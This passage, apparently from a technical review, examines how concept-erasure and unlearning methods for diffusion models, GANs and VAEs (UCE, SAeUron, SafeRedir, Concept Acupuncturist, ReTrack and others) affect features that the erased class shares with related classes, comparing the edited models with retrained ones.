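When the edit changes the output for "horse", the output for "donkey" moves in the same direction, by an amount that depends on how similar the two embeddings are. Suppose both embeddings have length 1, their cosine is 0.8, and $\delta=0.1$. If the list of preserved words is empty, the edit moves "horse" 91% of the way from its original output to its target, and "donkey" shifts by 73% of that original-to-target distance. Putting "donkey" on the list reduces its shift to 14%, while "horse" still moves 81% of the way. "Zebra", which is not on the list and has a cosine of 0.8 with both words, then shifts by 42%, because the list protects unlisted words only as far as they resemble listed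 ones.

The relevant overlap is in the text embeddings, and it differs between encoders. Wang and colleagues found that nine of ten concepts overlapped with others in the CLIP embeddings of SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. They found no measurable overlap for any of five concepts in the T5 encoder of another model, FLUX. A closed-form edit might affect other concepts less in a model with such an encoder. According to *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), these edits may also suppress other, permitted things in the same scene because they act on the whole picture.

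RECE adds a search to UCE. After the edit, some other vector $e'$ may still make the new matrices return nearly what the old ones returned for "horse". RECE looks for it by solving

$$\min_{e'}\sum_{W}\|We'-W_0e\|^2+\delta'\|e'\|^2$$

over the edited matrices, adds $e'$ to the list of embeddings to erase, and edits again. It repeats this several times. The search would be pointless if changing the response to one word had removed horses from the model.

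### What redirection can leave in place

A UCE edit modifies only the key and value matrices, so the layers that turn internal signals into legs, manes and fields are untouched. It changes the link between a word and those layers, and any other input that produces the right signals should still give a horse. Such inputs exist, according to Wang and colleagues, because text encoders often treat a prompt as a loose bag of words. "Jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" can together produce much the same activations as "horse". This is how horses still appear in images from the ESD-edited model that draws good donkeys.

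For methods that retrain more of the network, the formulas don't determine what happens to the image features. Selective Amnesia, SalUn and Score Forgetting Distillation can all reach a low loss by remapping the label. They also start from weights that already draw horses well, and their retain terms reward keeping whatever features donkeys and zebras use. Most shared features should therefore survive, and perhaps some class-specific ones too, since a feature that no label uses any longer does not raise the loss. Gradient ascent is the exception because it degrades the image features directly, but it cannot limit the damage to horses.

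More recent methods, such as AdvUnlearn (2024) and STEREO (2025), search for prompts besides the class name that bring the class back, and train the model against those as well. Each added prompt makes the edit more likely to affect features that other classes use. In Wang and colleagues' example, STEREO stops prompts about jockeys from producing the erased class, but the model can no longer draw a donkey properly.

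## How do edits to activations suppress a class?

An activation edit changes some of a network's activations each time the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt embedding counts as an activation because the text encoder computes it for each prompt. Since the weights still hold everything the model learned about the class, these methods suppress the class without removing it. They differ in how much they change the rest of the image.

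### Subtracting a direction

The simplest activation edit is steering. An experimenter runs the model on many prompts with horses and many without, records the activation vector $a$ at one layer, and takes the difference between the two averages. During generation, the edit subtracts this difference, scaled by a strength $s$:

$$v=\bar a_{\text{horse}}-\bar a_{\text{other}},\qquad a'=a-s\,v$$

The direction $v$ contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, so the comparison set determines whether the edit also removes shared features. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, one for legs and one for a feature only horses have. Horses average $(4,3)$, donkeys $(4,0)$, and all the other classes together $(1,0)$, because most of them have no legs. The table shows the result with $s=1$. Its last column uses projection instead, which removes only the part of the activation that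 lies along $v$, as gradient surgery does with gradients.

| Comparison set | Direction | Horse after subtraction | Donkey after subtraction | Donkey after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other classes | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Donkeys only | (0, 3) | (4, 0) | (4, −3) | (4, 0) |

Comparing horses with everything else produces a direction, half of which represents legs, so removing it also degrades donkeys. Comparing horses with donkeys leaves the legs intact, but plain subtraction still pushes the donkey's second number to −3, a value that later layers may never have received in training. Projection avoids this, but it works this well only because one number in the example is specific to horses, and a real layer may not have such a number.

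Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, steered an image classifier away from one class at a time, which cut its accuracy on that class to almost zero and had little effect on the others. But the ten classes included churches, golf balls and chain saws, which have little in common. A classifier also only has to stop recognising the class, whereas a generator has to draw something in its place.

### Editing the prompt embedding

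SAFREE (2025) applies projection to the prompt. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, describe it as projecting the embeddings of harmful words so that they end up perpendicular to the harmful concept. A concept usually has several phrasings, so the general form of such a projection uses a subspace, meaning all combinations of several directions. With the embeddings of those phrasings as the columns of a matrix $C$, the edited embedding of a word is

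$$e'=e-C(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}e$$

If the subspace contains only "horse", and "donkey" has a cosine of 0.8 with it, projection would remove the part of the "donkey" embedding shared with "horse" and shorten the embedding to 60% of its length. SAFREE limits the damage by projecting only the words it identifies as harmful, so a prompt about donkeys is unaffected unless SAFREE mistakes "donkey" for one of them.

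Cywiński and Deja (2025) write in *SAeUron* that SEOT (2024) also removes unwanted content from the text embedding. In the benchmark they used, a classifier still recognised the unwanted object in about 77% of SEOT's images. Removing content from text embeddings is hard because the encoder mixes information from different words. In "a horse with a saddle", the vector for "saddle" can contain information about the horse.

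*SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier to check both the prompt embedding and the half-finished picture for unwanted content at each step of generation. If the classifier finds any, a second network shifts the embedding towards a harmless meaning. This network predicts a direction for the shift, a mask that selects the words to move, and a strength for each word. In the paper's example, a prompt for a naked woman on a rock by a waterfall yields a clothed woman in the same setting. Because the classifier also checks the picture, it might catch a horse that the prompt never names.

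All three methods control what the image network receives from the text. *Concept Steerers* (2025) also does this, using the kind of autoencoder described below. *SAEmnesia* (2025) warns that working only on the text encoder can defend poorly against attacks that exploit the deeper layers.

### Steering the noise prediction

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD, 2023) acts at the other end of the network, on its noise prediction. It extends classifier-free guidance with a second text that describes the unwanted content. In simplified form, the sampler uses

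$$\hat\epsilon=\hat\epsilon_{\text{blank}}+\lambda(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\hat\epsilon_{\text{blank}})-s(\hat\epsilon_{\text{unwanted}}-\hat\epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

ESD trains the last term into the weights. SLD recomputes it at each denoising step, so an operator can change the unwanted text or the strength $s$ between images. Like ESD, SLD doesn't separate shared features from class-specific ones, so a sampler that applied the term to every prompt would push images of donkeys away from legs and grass.

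### Splitting an activation into features

Steering and guidance treat a class as a single direction. A sparse autoencoder is meant to split activations into smaller parts first, so that an edit can be limited to some of them. Single neurons don't work well as these parts because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Cywiński and Deja trained theirs on Stable Diffusion v1.5. To find the right layer, they disabled the cross-attention blocks one at a time and chose the block whose loss degraded objects most. They did the same for artistic styles and arrived at a different block. The output of each block is a grid of 16 by 16 positions, each corresponding to a patch of the picture and holding a vector $x$ of 1,280 numbers. The autoencoder turns $x$ into 20,480 feature activations, keeps the largest and sets the others to zero:

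$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

On average, only 32 features stay active per position. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a fixed offset $b$ plus a weighted sum of about 32 directions. Training minimises $\|x-\hat x\|^2$, with a small extra term that revives features which have stopped firing. The training data came from 81,600 prompts, with 50 denoising steps per picture. The autoencoder received no class labels. Because so few features can be active at once, it reduces the error most by learning directions that recur across many pictures.

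The reconstruction missed 18% of the variance in the block for objects. SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja's unlearning method, therefore adds the missing part back after each edit. If it changes no features in an activation, the activation stays the same.

### Picking the features of a class

To find the features for horses, SAeUron compares pictures with and without them. For feature $i$ at each denoising step it computes

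$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(\text{horse})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{horse})}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{other})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{other})}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation. Each fraction is the feature's share of all activity, so a feature that fires everywhere scores near zero. Almost all features do. SAeUron selects those above a very high percentile, which came to 1.9 per object on average.

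The score is better at rejecting features shared by many classes than features shared by two. UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark Cywiński and Deja used, has twenty object classes. Suppose a feature supplies 30% of the activity on horses and 30% on one of the other nineteen classes. If all classes are equally active overall, its score is $0.30-0.30/19\approx0.28$, compared with 0.30 for a feature that only horses use. A leg feature shared by all animals would score lower, but a feature shared only by horses and donkeys would score almost as high as a horse-only feature. UnlearnCanvas has no donkeys, so tests on it were unlikely to reveal this weakness.

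During generation, SAeUron changes a selected feature wherever it is more active than its average over the whole comparison set:

$$z_i\;\rightarrow\;\gamma\,\mu_i(\text{horse})\,z_i,\qquad \gamma<0$$

The negative multiplier $\gamma$ reverses the feature's direction, which pushes the activations away from the horse instead of only switching the feature off. For horses, Cywiński and Deja used a multiplier of −20 and a threshold that admits about two features. The multipliers for other objects ranged from −1 to −30. If the two features held all the information about horses at that point in the network, setting them to zero should have been enough. The need for such large negative values suggests that other features, or later blocks, also contribute to the horse.

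Cywiński and Deja also classified pictures by comparing their feature activations with those of known examples. The selected features gave high accuracy at most denoising steps, but the same number of randomly chosen features still did far better than guessing. Information about the class is therefore spread well beyond the features that SAeUron turns down.

The selected features look specific to their classes. Butterfly features activated on the butterfly in any artistic style, and a language model shown the patches where a rabbit feature was active described them as faces and ears. But the method depends on the autoencoder's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on half of the benchmark's fifty styles, it suppressed almost 100% of those styles but only 51% of the others.

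### Pushing too hard

Large multipliers also produce activations that never occurred in the diffusion model's training. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after SAeUron's edits. At the median multiplier, 28% of the values fell outside the original distribution. Typical vectors had a length of about 100, but some edited ones reached 1,000. An automatic judge found visible defects, such as grey blobs, in 57% of SAeUron's edited pictures and 2% of unedited ones. When the target class was horses, strong multipliers caused severe defects, while weak ones left parts of the horse visible.

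An edit counts as a success if the classifier no longer recognises a horse in the image, even if the edit has left a grey blob there. Unlearning accuracy therefore overstates how cleanly the method removes a horse from an image.

Cassano and colleagues use the autoencoder only as a detector. Wherever a horse feature fires, they replace the whole activation vector with one from a random position in the same picture where none fires. This cut the share of defective pictures from 57% to 16%. The share fell from 98% to 4% for birds, but only from 57% to 53% for dogs. They also had to replace the patches next to each detected one. Doing so raised unlearning accuracy from 49% to 85%, so the surrounding patches evidently hold enough of an object for the model to regenerate it.

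Patch replacement removes shared and class-specific features together. Where the detector fires on a horse, the legs and coat are removed along with the rest of the animal. A donkey in another picture keeps its legs because the detector does not fire there. If the detector did fire on donkeys, patch replacement would remove them too.

### When a chosen feature also serves another class

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, found that SAeUron's feature sets for different objects overlap substantially. Limiting an autoencoder to a few features at a time favors sharing one feature among several classes. Turning down that feature then affects all of those classes.

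The effect was clearest when the target was a combination, such as dogs in a cartoon style, and the test prompts shared only half of it. Removing that target with SAeUron also damaged images of flowers in a cartoon style. SAeUron scored 17% and 76% on the two measures of how well such partial matches survive, and it removed the target itself only 63% of the time.

Their remedy, SAEParate, trains the autoencoder with class labels. They pool the features of each picture over the patches that respond to the class's name, and scale the result to a vector $u$ of length 1. For two pictures $i$ and $j$ of the same class, training then also reduces

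$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i\cdot u_k/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the other pictures in the batch and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls when pictures of one class use similar features and pictures of different classes use different ones. In one group of objects, the overlap between selected sets fell to zero. On the combination test, the two scores for partial matches rose to 93% and 92%, and removal of the target rose to 94%. The price was a somewhat worse reconstruction, with the unexplained variance rising from 17% to 22% in a smaller training run.

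For single objects, the gain was almost entirely in suppression, which rose from 79% to 95%. Other objects were still generated correctly about 96% of the time with either autoencoder. Overlap seems to have harmed the retain classes little in that test, perhaps because few of the twenty objects resemble one another.

SAEParate changes how the autoencoder represents the diffusion model's activations but does not change the diffusion model itself. A feature that fires only on horses can still include a horse's legs, while another feature includes a donkey's. Turning down the first would remove legs from horses but not from donkeys, even if the diffusion model uses the same weights to draw both animals' legs. For activation edits, shared weights may therefore matter less than whether the activations indicate which class the model is drawing.

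How much a class loses also depends on whether other features can identify it. In Flovik's classifier, one feature responded to towers, both on churches and on old petrol pumps. Flovik used it to guide a permanent change to the classifier's weights. Suppressing the feature reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, which the classifier could presumably still recognise by steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws rose slightly, because the tower feature had counted against them. Having other features probably helps less in a generator, which may draw churches without towers once it loses the tower feature.

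### Turning an activation edit into a weight edit

Concept Acupuncturist, Xiahou and colleagues' method, uses sparse autoencoders to decide what to change and then trains the change into the weights. It starts with existing autoencoders for four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion. It scores every feature much as SAeUron does, picks the block with the highest-scoring feature, and keeps the features in that block that score at least a fifth as high. Some concepts are concentrated in fewer features than others. Turning down one feature removed nudity, but none of the top five features for churches could remove a church by itself.

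The method multiplies the strongest feature by a negative factor (−9 for churches) and the weaker ones by proportionally smaller factors. It then decodes the result into the output that the block should have produced. These corrected outputs become training targets for the block's own weights. A second set of targets, the block's unaltered outputs for other prompts, holds the rest in place:

$$L=\sum_{\text{target}}\|f_\theta(x)-y_{\text{corrected}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{\text{other}}\|f_\theta(x)-y_{\text{original}}\|^2$$

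Here each sum stands for an average over its set of examples. After training, the autoencoder is no longer needed.

Xiahou and colleagues propose two scores for how precisely an edit removes a concept. The Feature Overlap score compares the 20 most active autoencoder features before and after the edit. If $r_c$ is the share that stays the same on prompts with the concept, and $r_{\neg c}$ the share that stays the same on other prompts, then

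$$\text{FO}=\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{\neg c}}{2}$$

The Feature Activation Correlation score (FAC) has the same form but replaces the two shares with cosine similarities between average activations. Averaged over four concepts (nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes), Concept Acupuncturist scored 0.90 on FO and 0.96 on FAC. The next best method, ESD, scored 0.76 and 0.73.

A perfect edit would score 1, but a score of 0.5, at the bottom of the scale, can mean either that the model has not changed at all or that the edit has disrupted every feature. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that both scores may favour methods based on autoencoders. Concept Acupuncturist trains a block to produce outputs with certain features turned down, and the scores then measure that block's features, so they largely test whether the training worked.

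A high score also doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone from the pictures. For parachutes, the method scored 0.85 on FO and 0.95 on FAC, yet a detector still found parachutes in 54% of the pictures. The other prompts in the test don't have to include closely related concepts, so the scores are little evidence of what happens to a chapel when the edit removes churches. The pictures showed one case of damage to a shared feature, in which the method sometimes removed the whole person when it suppressed nudity.

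Suppression can weaken when two removed concepts lie in the same block. Churches and parachutes share a block, and after edits for both, suppression of churches fell from 80% to 64%. Nudity and Van Gogh's style lie in different blocks, and combining their edits left both as well suppressed as before. Image quality worsened for both pairs.

### What happens when someone leaves the edit out

An operator can reverse an activation edit by switching it off, which Kim and colleagues list as an advantage. The same autoencoder can suppress many classes, so the operator can also restore horses while keeping another class suppressed. To reverse a weight edit exactly, a developer needs a copy of the old weights. A developer who has removed three classes one after another and wants to restore only the first has to go back to the original model and repeat the other two edits.

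A weight edit applies to every prompt, which is how a closed-form edit aimed at "horse" also shifts "donkey". Among activation edits, plain steering also subtracts the same vector from everything, but SAeUron acts only at the positions and denoising steps where a chosen feature is unusually active, and SafeRedir acts only when its classifier is triggered. These conditions can protect donkeys completely if the detector can tell them from horses. But any horse the detector misses is generated unedited, a failure that weight edits do not have.

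Activation edits also slow down image generation. Xiahou and colleagues found that SAFREE added 14% to generation time and SAeUron added 73% on SDXL-Turbo, which needs only one to four steps per picture. On the slower Stable Diffusion v1.5, Kim and colleagues put SAeUron's overhead at about 2%.

SafeRedir and Concept Acupuncturist differ most when people have the model's weights. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who can only send prompts to a model that someone else runs, and so can't turn SafeRedir off. But anyone who downloads the model can run it without the added module and get horses at full quality, with no retraining or prompt search. Concept Acupuncturist prevents this because the released weights already contain the edit. To get churches back, an attacker would have to find prompts that get around the edit or change the weights again.

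## Which features leave with the class, and which stay?

A model retrained without horses still learns about legs and coats from other animals. If unlearning is judged against that model, damaging these features is an error.

The argument is weaker for a feature that the model learned mostly from the forget class. Suppose a training set contains 5,000 horses, 50 donkeys and no other hooved animals. The original model learns about hooves mainly from horses, which helps it draw donkeys. A model retrained without horses has only the 50 donkeys to learn hooves from, so it probably draws them worse. To match the retrained model, an edit would have to make the donkeys worse, but the definition of class-targeted unlearning requires the other classes to stay unchanged.

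The right standard depends on why someone requests unlearning. If a photographer withdraws permission to use some horse pictures, the model's donkey pictures should arguably stop benefiting from them. If the aim is only to stop the model from drawing horses, making its donkey pictures worse achieves nothing.

### What retraining would keep

For diffusion models there is a formula for what retraining teaches. An unlearning method called ReTrack (2026) starts from it, and Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *GUDA*, give the derivation. Retraining uses only noisy versions of the retain pictures. For a given noisy picture $x_t$, the expected error is smallest if the network predicts the average noise over all the retain pictures that could lie underneath, weighted by how likely each one is:

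$$\bar\epsilon(x_t)=\sum_r w_r\,\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad w_r\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

Each $x_r$ is a retain picture, and the weights $w_r$ add up to 1. Predicting this noise means guessing that the clean picture is a weighted average of retain pictures. If $x_t$ is a noisy picture of a horse, the retain pictures closest to it get most of the weight, so the guess looks like the remaining animals that most resemble the horse.

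Suppose again that two numbers describe each picture, one for legs and one for a feature only horses have. Horses are $(4,3)$, donkeys $(4,0)$ and all other pictures $(1,0)$. Take a noisy horse in which the random noise happens to be zero. The horse-only number in the guess is always 0, because no retain picture has that feature. The leg number depends on the other pictures in the training set:

| Retain pictures | Legs at medium noise ($\bar\alpha_t=0.5$) | Legs at heavy noise ($\bar\alpha_t=0.1$) |
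|---|---|---|
| One other picture per donkey | 3.97 | 2.87 |
| A hundred other pictures per donkey | 2.42 | 1.05 |
| No donkeys | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the retained pictures include many donkeys, retraining keeps the leg feature and drops the horse-only feature, which is what most people would want from an edit. When donkeys are rare, retraining also removes much of the leg feature. How much of a shared feature survives retraining depends on how many retained pictures have it and how closely those pictures resemble the forget class.

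The formula exaggerates the loss somewhat. A network that fitted it perfectly could only redraw its training pictures, but real networks generalise, and might still combine legs with other things after training on only a few donkeys. The formula also describes a model without labels, so it doesn't specify what a labelled model should draw when asked for a horse. Murata and colleagues address this in a text-to-image model by choosing a substitute prompt. To unlearn an artistic style, they keep the prompt's subject, such as dogs, and replace the words for the style with words for a similar style that the model should keep.

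### Comparing edited models with retrained ones

Murata and colleagues wanted to know which part of the training data a generated picture owes most to. They trained one diffusion model on all of CIFAR-10 and ten more with one class missing from each. For a generated picture $x$, they define the influence of class $k$ as

$$\text{ELBO}(x;\text{full model})-\text{ELBO}(x;\text{model without class }k)$$

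where ELBO is the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood. If a picture becomes much less likely once the horses are gone, horses mattered to it. Retraining ten models took about 207 hours, so Murata and colleagues tried unlearned models instead, which took about one. They then checked how often the two sets of models named the same most influential class for 2,048 pictures.

Murata and colleagues found that models edited with ReTrack's loss agreed with the retrained ones on the most influential class for 72.7% of the pictures, compared with 61.9% for ESD's loss. Random guessing would give 10%. A stronger baseline, which involves no unlearning, is to choose the class whose training pictures CLIP rates most similar to the generated one. This gave 66.2%, presumably because the most influential class for a picture of a horse is horses in most cases, and a good measure of image similarity can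 identify it. ESD's loss scored below this baseline, which fits its design, since it pushes the model away from everything the label adds, while ReTrack's loss aims at the target that retraining would set.

The rest of the ranking is more informative about shared features, because if horse pictures become less likely when deer are missing from the training data, horses and deer probably share features. Across all ten classes, the rank correlation with the retrained models was only 0.27 for ReTrack, 0.24 for ESD and 0.25 for CLIP, where 1 would mean an identical order. The edited models reproduce the main effect of losing a class fairly well, but these correlations are little evidence that they reproduce its smaller effects on related classes.

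Some of the disagreement is measurement error. Many classes contribute almost nothing to a given picture, and their ranking is probably close to random. Even the top class is uncertain. When Murata and colleagues estimated the likelihood more directly, the same retrained models gave the same top class as before for only 68.3% of the pictures. Against this stricter standard, ReTrack's agreement fell to 64.5% and ESD's to 54.4%. The experiment also used only one retrained model per missing class, so it can't show how often two retrained models would agree. An agreement of 72.7% may be close to the highest possible.

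The models' agreement with the reference rose from 61.0% after ten unlearning passes through the data to 72.7% after twenty, then stayed about level up to fifty. Agreement was almost the same whether ReTrack averaged over the fifty nearest retain pictures (72.7%) or used only the nearest one (72.5%), as expected from the formula if one picture usually has most of the weight.

Retraining from scratch ten times was feasible because CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. For Stable Diffusion, Murata and colleagues used a weaker reference. They trained the finished model further on sixty artistic styles, and made each reference by repeating this extra training with one style left out. The unlearned models gave the same result as these references for the most influential of sixteen styles in 45.6% of cases, compared with 33.8% for CLIP. But Stable Diffusion's original training pictures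 may well have included similar styles, so leaving a style out of the extra training did not exclude it as fully as retraining the CIFAR-10 models without horses.

The style experiment offers a small test of the idea that retraining replaces a missing class with its nearest relatives. Redirecting prompts towards similar styles gave the 45.6%, compared with 44.7% for randomly chosen styles and 40.0% for removing the style words without a replacement. Having a replacement clearly helped, but its similarity to the original style mattered much less.

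Other comparisons with retrained models reveal less about features. The close match between Tai and colleagues' pruned diffusion model and a retrained one shows only that both had almost stopped generating the class. In *Designing to Forget*, Zheng, Tai and Yeh (2026) build networks that consult stored training pictures every time they run. An operator can make such a network forget birds by deleting the bird pictures from the store, without changing the weights. On ImageNet classification, the gap between this method's predictions and a retrained model's was 11% smaller than the gap for existing unlearning methods on ordinary networks.

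That result comes from a classifier, and the way it works doesn't carry over directly to generators. The classifier's answer is a weighted vote among the labels of the stored pictures:

$$\hat y=\sum_i a_i\,y_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of stored picture $i$, and the weight $a_i$ increases with how closely that picture matches the new one. Once the birds are deleted from the store, no votes for "bird" remain. A generator, however, can't produce a picture by voting on labels. In Zheng and colleagues' diffusion model, the stored pictures enter in the middle of the network, and the layers before and after that point keep weights learned partly from birds. So shared features should remain after the deletion, and some features that only birds have might too.

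### Removing more than retraining would

Edits can also overshoot the retrained reference. Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt then Unlearn*, removed features such as bangs and eyeglasses from StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic faces. A classifier sorted 1,000 generated faces into those with the unwanted feature and those without. Tiwary and colleagues trained a copy of the GAN on the unwanted faces, then trained the original on the others with an extra loss that pushed its weights $\theta$ away from the copy's weights $\theta_N$:

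$$L_{\text{repulsion}}=\exp\left(-\alpha\|\theta-\theta_N\|^2\right)$$

For comparison, they trained new GANs from scratch on data without the feature. They also tried a gentler edit, training the original GAN on the acceptable faces with elastic weight consolidation. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of generated faces the classifier flagged. The last two columns give the FID between each edited GAN's pictures and the retrained GAN's, where a lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

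| Feature | Retrained: reduction | Gentle edit: reduction | Repulsion: reduction | Gentle edit: FID to retrained | Repulsion: FID to retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 84.5% | 76.2% | 90.5% | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| Hats | 98.7% | 74.1% | 94.4% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Baldness | 72.1% | 55.7% | 94.0% | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Eyeglasses | 58.6% | 46.5% | 93.6% | 6.6 | 9.8 |

It is odd that a GAN trained without eyeglasses still generates 41% as many as before. The simplest explanation is classifier error, which has a large effect when a feature is rare. Mandal and Gottwald count glasses on 6.5% of the faces in CelebA, the source of Tiwary and colleagues' training set. Suppose the original GAN generates glasses at the same rate, and the classifier detects all of them but also flags 4.4% of faces without them. It would then flag 10.6% of the original GAN's pictures. If a GAN never generated glasses, the classifier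 would still flag 4.4% of its pictures, a reduction of about 58%. Some mislabelled training pictures could have the same effect.

The repulsion method reduced the flagged faces by 93.6%, far more than retraining did. But the classifier that measured the result had also chosen which faces to unlearn. If it mistook shadows around the eyes for glasses, the edit learned to remove shadows too, and its score improved as a result. Retraining didn't penalize shadows, so some of the extra removal would then be damage to a shared feature, judged against the retrained GAN. The FID scores are consistent with this explanation, since for glasses the repulsion method ended up considerably farther from the retrained GAN than the gentle edit did. But FID is also affected by differences in overall image quality, so these scores can't establish that shadows were the cause.

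Tiwary and colleagues found that a cruder edit also damaged a correlated feature. The edit moves the weights in a straight line away from those of a copy of the model that draws only unwanted faces. It reduced bangs by 89.5%, but the faces in the sample pictures also lost feminine features, because bangs and female faces are correlated in the data. The researchers report that with the repulsion method, the samples lost only the bangs.

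Retraining a GAN without bangs would also change the ratio of men to women. If the training set has 600 women and 400 men, and 120 of the women and 20 of the men have bangs, deleting everyone with bangs leaves 480 women and 380 men. The share of men rises from 40% to about 44%, so an edited GAN that generates somewhat more male faces would match the retrained one. An edit that turns individual women with bangs into men would be harder to defend, but counting male faces alone can't distinguish the two.

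### Smiles, hair and handwritten digits

Mandal and Gottwald compared the faces that their model, a VAE, generated from the same random codes before and after an edit. They used UNO, the method that penalizes overlap between gradients, to remove the class "male", which made up about 29% of the generated faces. The male faces became female and smiled more broadly. Mandal and Gottwald also noticed more eye make-up on the female faces.

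They attribute the smiles to women smiling more than men in photographs. The retain set contained only women, so further training on it also favours smiling. Smiling is a shared feature that became more common because it was unevenly distributed between the two classes. A model retrained on women alone would also generate more smiles overall than the original, so this change isn't necessarily an error.

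However, the edit also made feminine features, such as smiles and make-up, more pronounced in faces that were already female. A model retrained only on women should draw women who smile about as often as those in its training data. If the edited model's women smile more often, the edit has overshot. Mandal and Gottwald judged the smiles and make-up by eye, so the size of the effect is unknown. Counting smiles in images from both models would show whether the edit overshot.

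Removing a combination of two features gave a clearer result. Mandal and Gottwald removed men with black or brown hair and kept blond men in the retain set. The edit turned the dark-haired men into women with dark hair, although making them blond would also have met its goal. It left men with blond hair or hats roughly as they were. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign that unlearning can remove some features of a class and keep the shared ones. But the edit changed the dark-haired men's sex, a feature they shared with the blond men in the retain set.

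The composition of the training data may explain which feature was lost. Dark-haired women are probably much more common in the retain set than blond men. Under the formula for retraining, a dark-haired man's replacement comes from the retain pictures nearest to him, and many of those would be dark-haired women. If so, a data set with many more blond men could give the opposite result, and the outcome would not depend on whether a feature is shared or specific to the class.

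Removing eyeglasses sometimes left dark skin around the eyes when the original face wore dark glasses. Mandal and Gottwald suggest that the small model had partly confused dark glasses with dark skin around the eyes during training, and that a larger model might separate them. A classifier might still detect eyeglasses in such a face, and similar mistakes could explain the leftover "eyeglasses" in Tiwary and colleagues' retrained GAN.

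The digit experiment makes it easier to see where a replacement comes from. Mandal and Gottwald's digit model compresses each picture into a code of two numbers, so they could map which codes produce which digit. After UNO removed the digit 1, codes that used to produce 1s mostly produced 8s, followed by 3s. On the map, the region for 1 shares its longest border with the region for 8. The map also suggested that removing 7s would mainly produce more 9s, and Mandal and Gottwald confirmed this. The other digits hardly changed.

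The digit result shows that a removed class can give way to its neighbours inside the model, and that we can predict which neighbour will gain most. These neighbours need not be the classes that look most alike to people. Most people would probably say that a 1 looks more like a 7 than like an 8. The digit model describes each picture with only two numbers, so the class regions have to fit together on a flat sheet, and some may share a border only for that reason. The face model uses 512 numbers, which leaves far more room for classes to lie near one another in different ways. The digit result is therefore better evidence for the general mechanism than for which features two classes share.

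Mandal and Gottwald chose labradors and mopeds as the replacements for golden retrievers, so their edits can't show what a model would generate if no replacement were specified. Redirection worked even with only thirteen pictures of the replacement class, although the results were then less varied.

Mandal and Gottwald's success criterion also depends on the classifier. For digits and faces, their classifiers were about 98% accurate, so they counted a class as unlearned once it made up 2% or less of the classifier's outputs. Their ImageNet classifier was about 82% accurate, so the threshold was 18%. Nearly a fifth of the pictures requested as golden retrievers could therefore still be golden retrievers when the class was counted as unlearned. The classifiers also detect only the forget class. Their outputs can show that male faces became rare, but someone had to look at the pictures to notice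 the smiles.

### Blue chairs and wooden birds

Text-to-image models let researchers test features by name. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SEE from 79 everyday objects, each combined with three sizes, three colours and three materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They applied six editing methods to Stable Diffusion: UCE, RECE, ESD, AdvUnlearn, MACE (2024) and SPM (2024).

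In one of their examples, none of the methods shown can draw a blue chair after removing "blue couch". A model retrained without blue couches could still learn from blue chairs and from couches in other colours, so by that standard the loss is an error. A likely cause, at least for closed-form edits, is that "blue couch" and "blue chair" have similar text embeddings. But this is a single example, and it doesn't show which features were lost. A grey chair would mean the model lost the colour, while a picture with no chair would suggest damage to its ability to draw furniture.

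Saha and colleagues measured, on a larger scale, a different effect in which an attribute meant for the removed object appears on another object. After removing an object, they wrote prompts that gave it an attribute and added a second object, as in "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". Ideally the edited model draws an ordinary bird and no bench, but in one of their pictures the bench disappeared and the bird became wooden.

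The evaluation used CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures to check whether the second object had taken on the attribute. Before any edit, this happened in about 35% of the pictures, since Stable Diffusion often attaches attributes to the wrong object. After the edits, the rate rose to between 52% and 62%, depending on the method and the scoring model. UCE had the smallest increase and SPM the largest.

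Here the shared feature survives but moves to another object. The edit targets the word "bench", while "wooden" stays in the prompt and still affects the image. Saha and colleagues examined the cross-attention maps, which show the parts of the image that each word influences, and found that "wooden" acted on the bench before the edit and on the bird afterwards. An edit can therefore leave the material feature intact and still spoil other objects by breaking the link between the feature and its original object.

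This is less clearly damage to the model. Without a bench in the image, "wooden" can only describe the bird or the background. A model that had never learned the word "bench" might also draw a wooden bird from this prompt. Retraining Stable Diffusion without benches would be the right comparison, but it would be enormously expensive. A cheaper control would be to replace "bench" with a made-up word in the unedited model's prompt and count how often the bird turns wooden.

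The missing object may not be the whole explanation, because the way an edit breaks the link also seems to matter. If the missing object explained everything, the methods that remove it most thoroughly should misplace the attribute most often. As measured by CLIP, RECE left the fewest objects with their attribute (24%), and the second object took on the attribute in 57% of pictures. SPM left more (33%), yet the attribute moved in 61%. This pattern is weak because it comes from only six methods.

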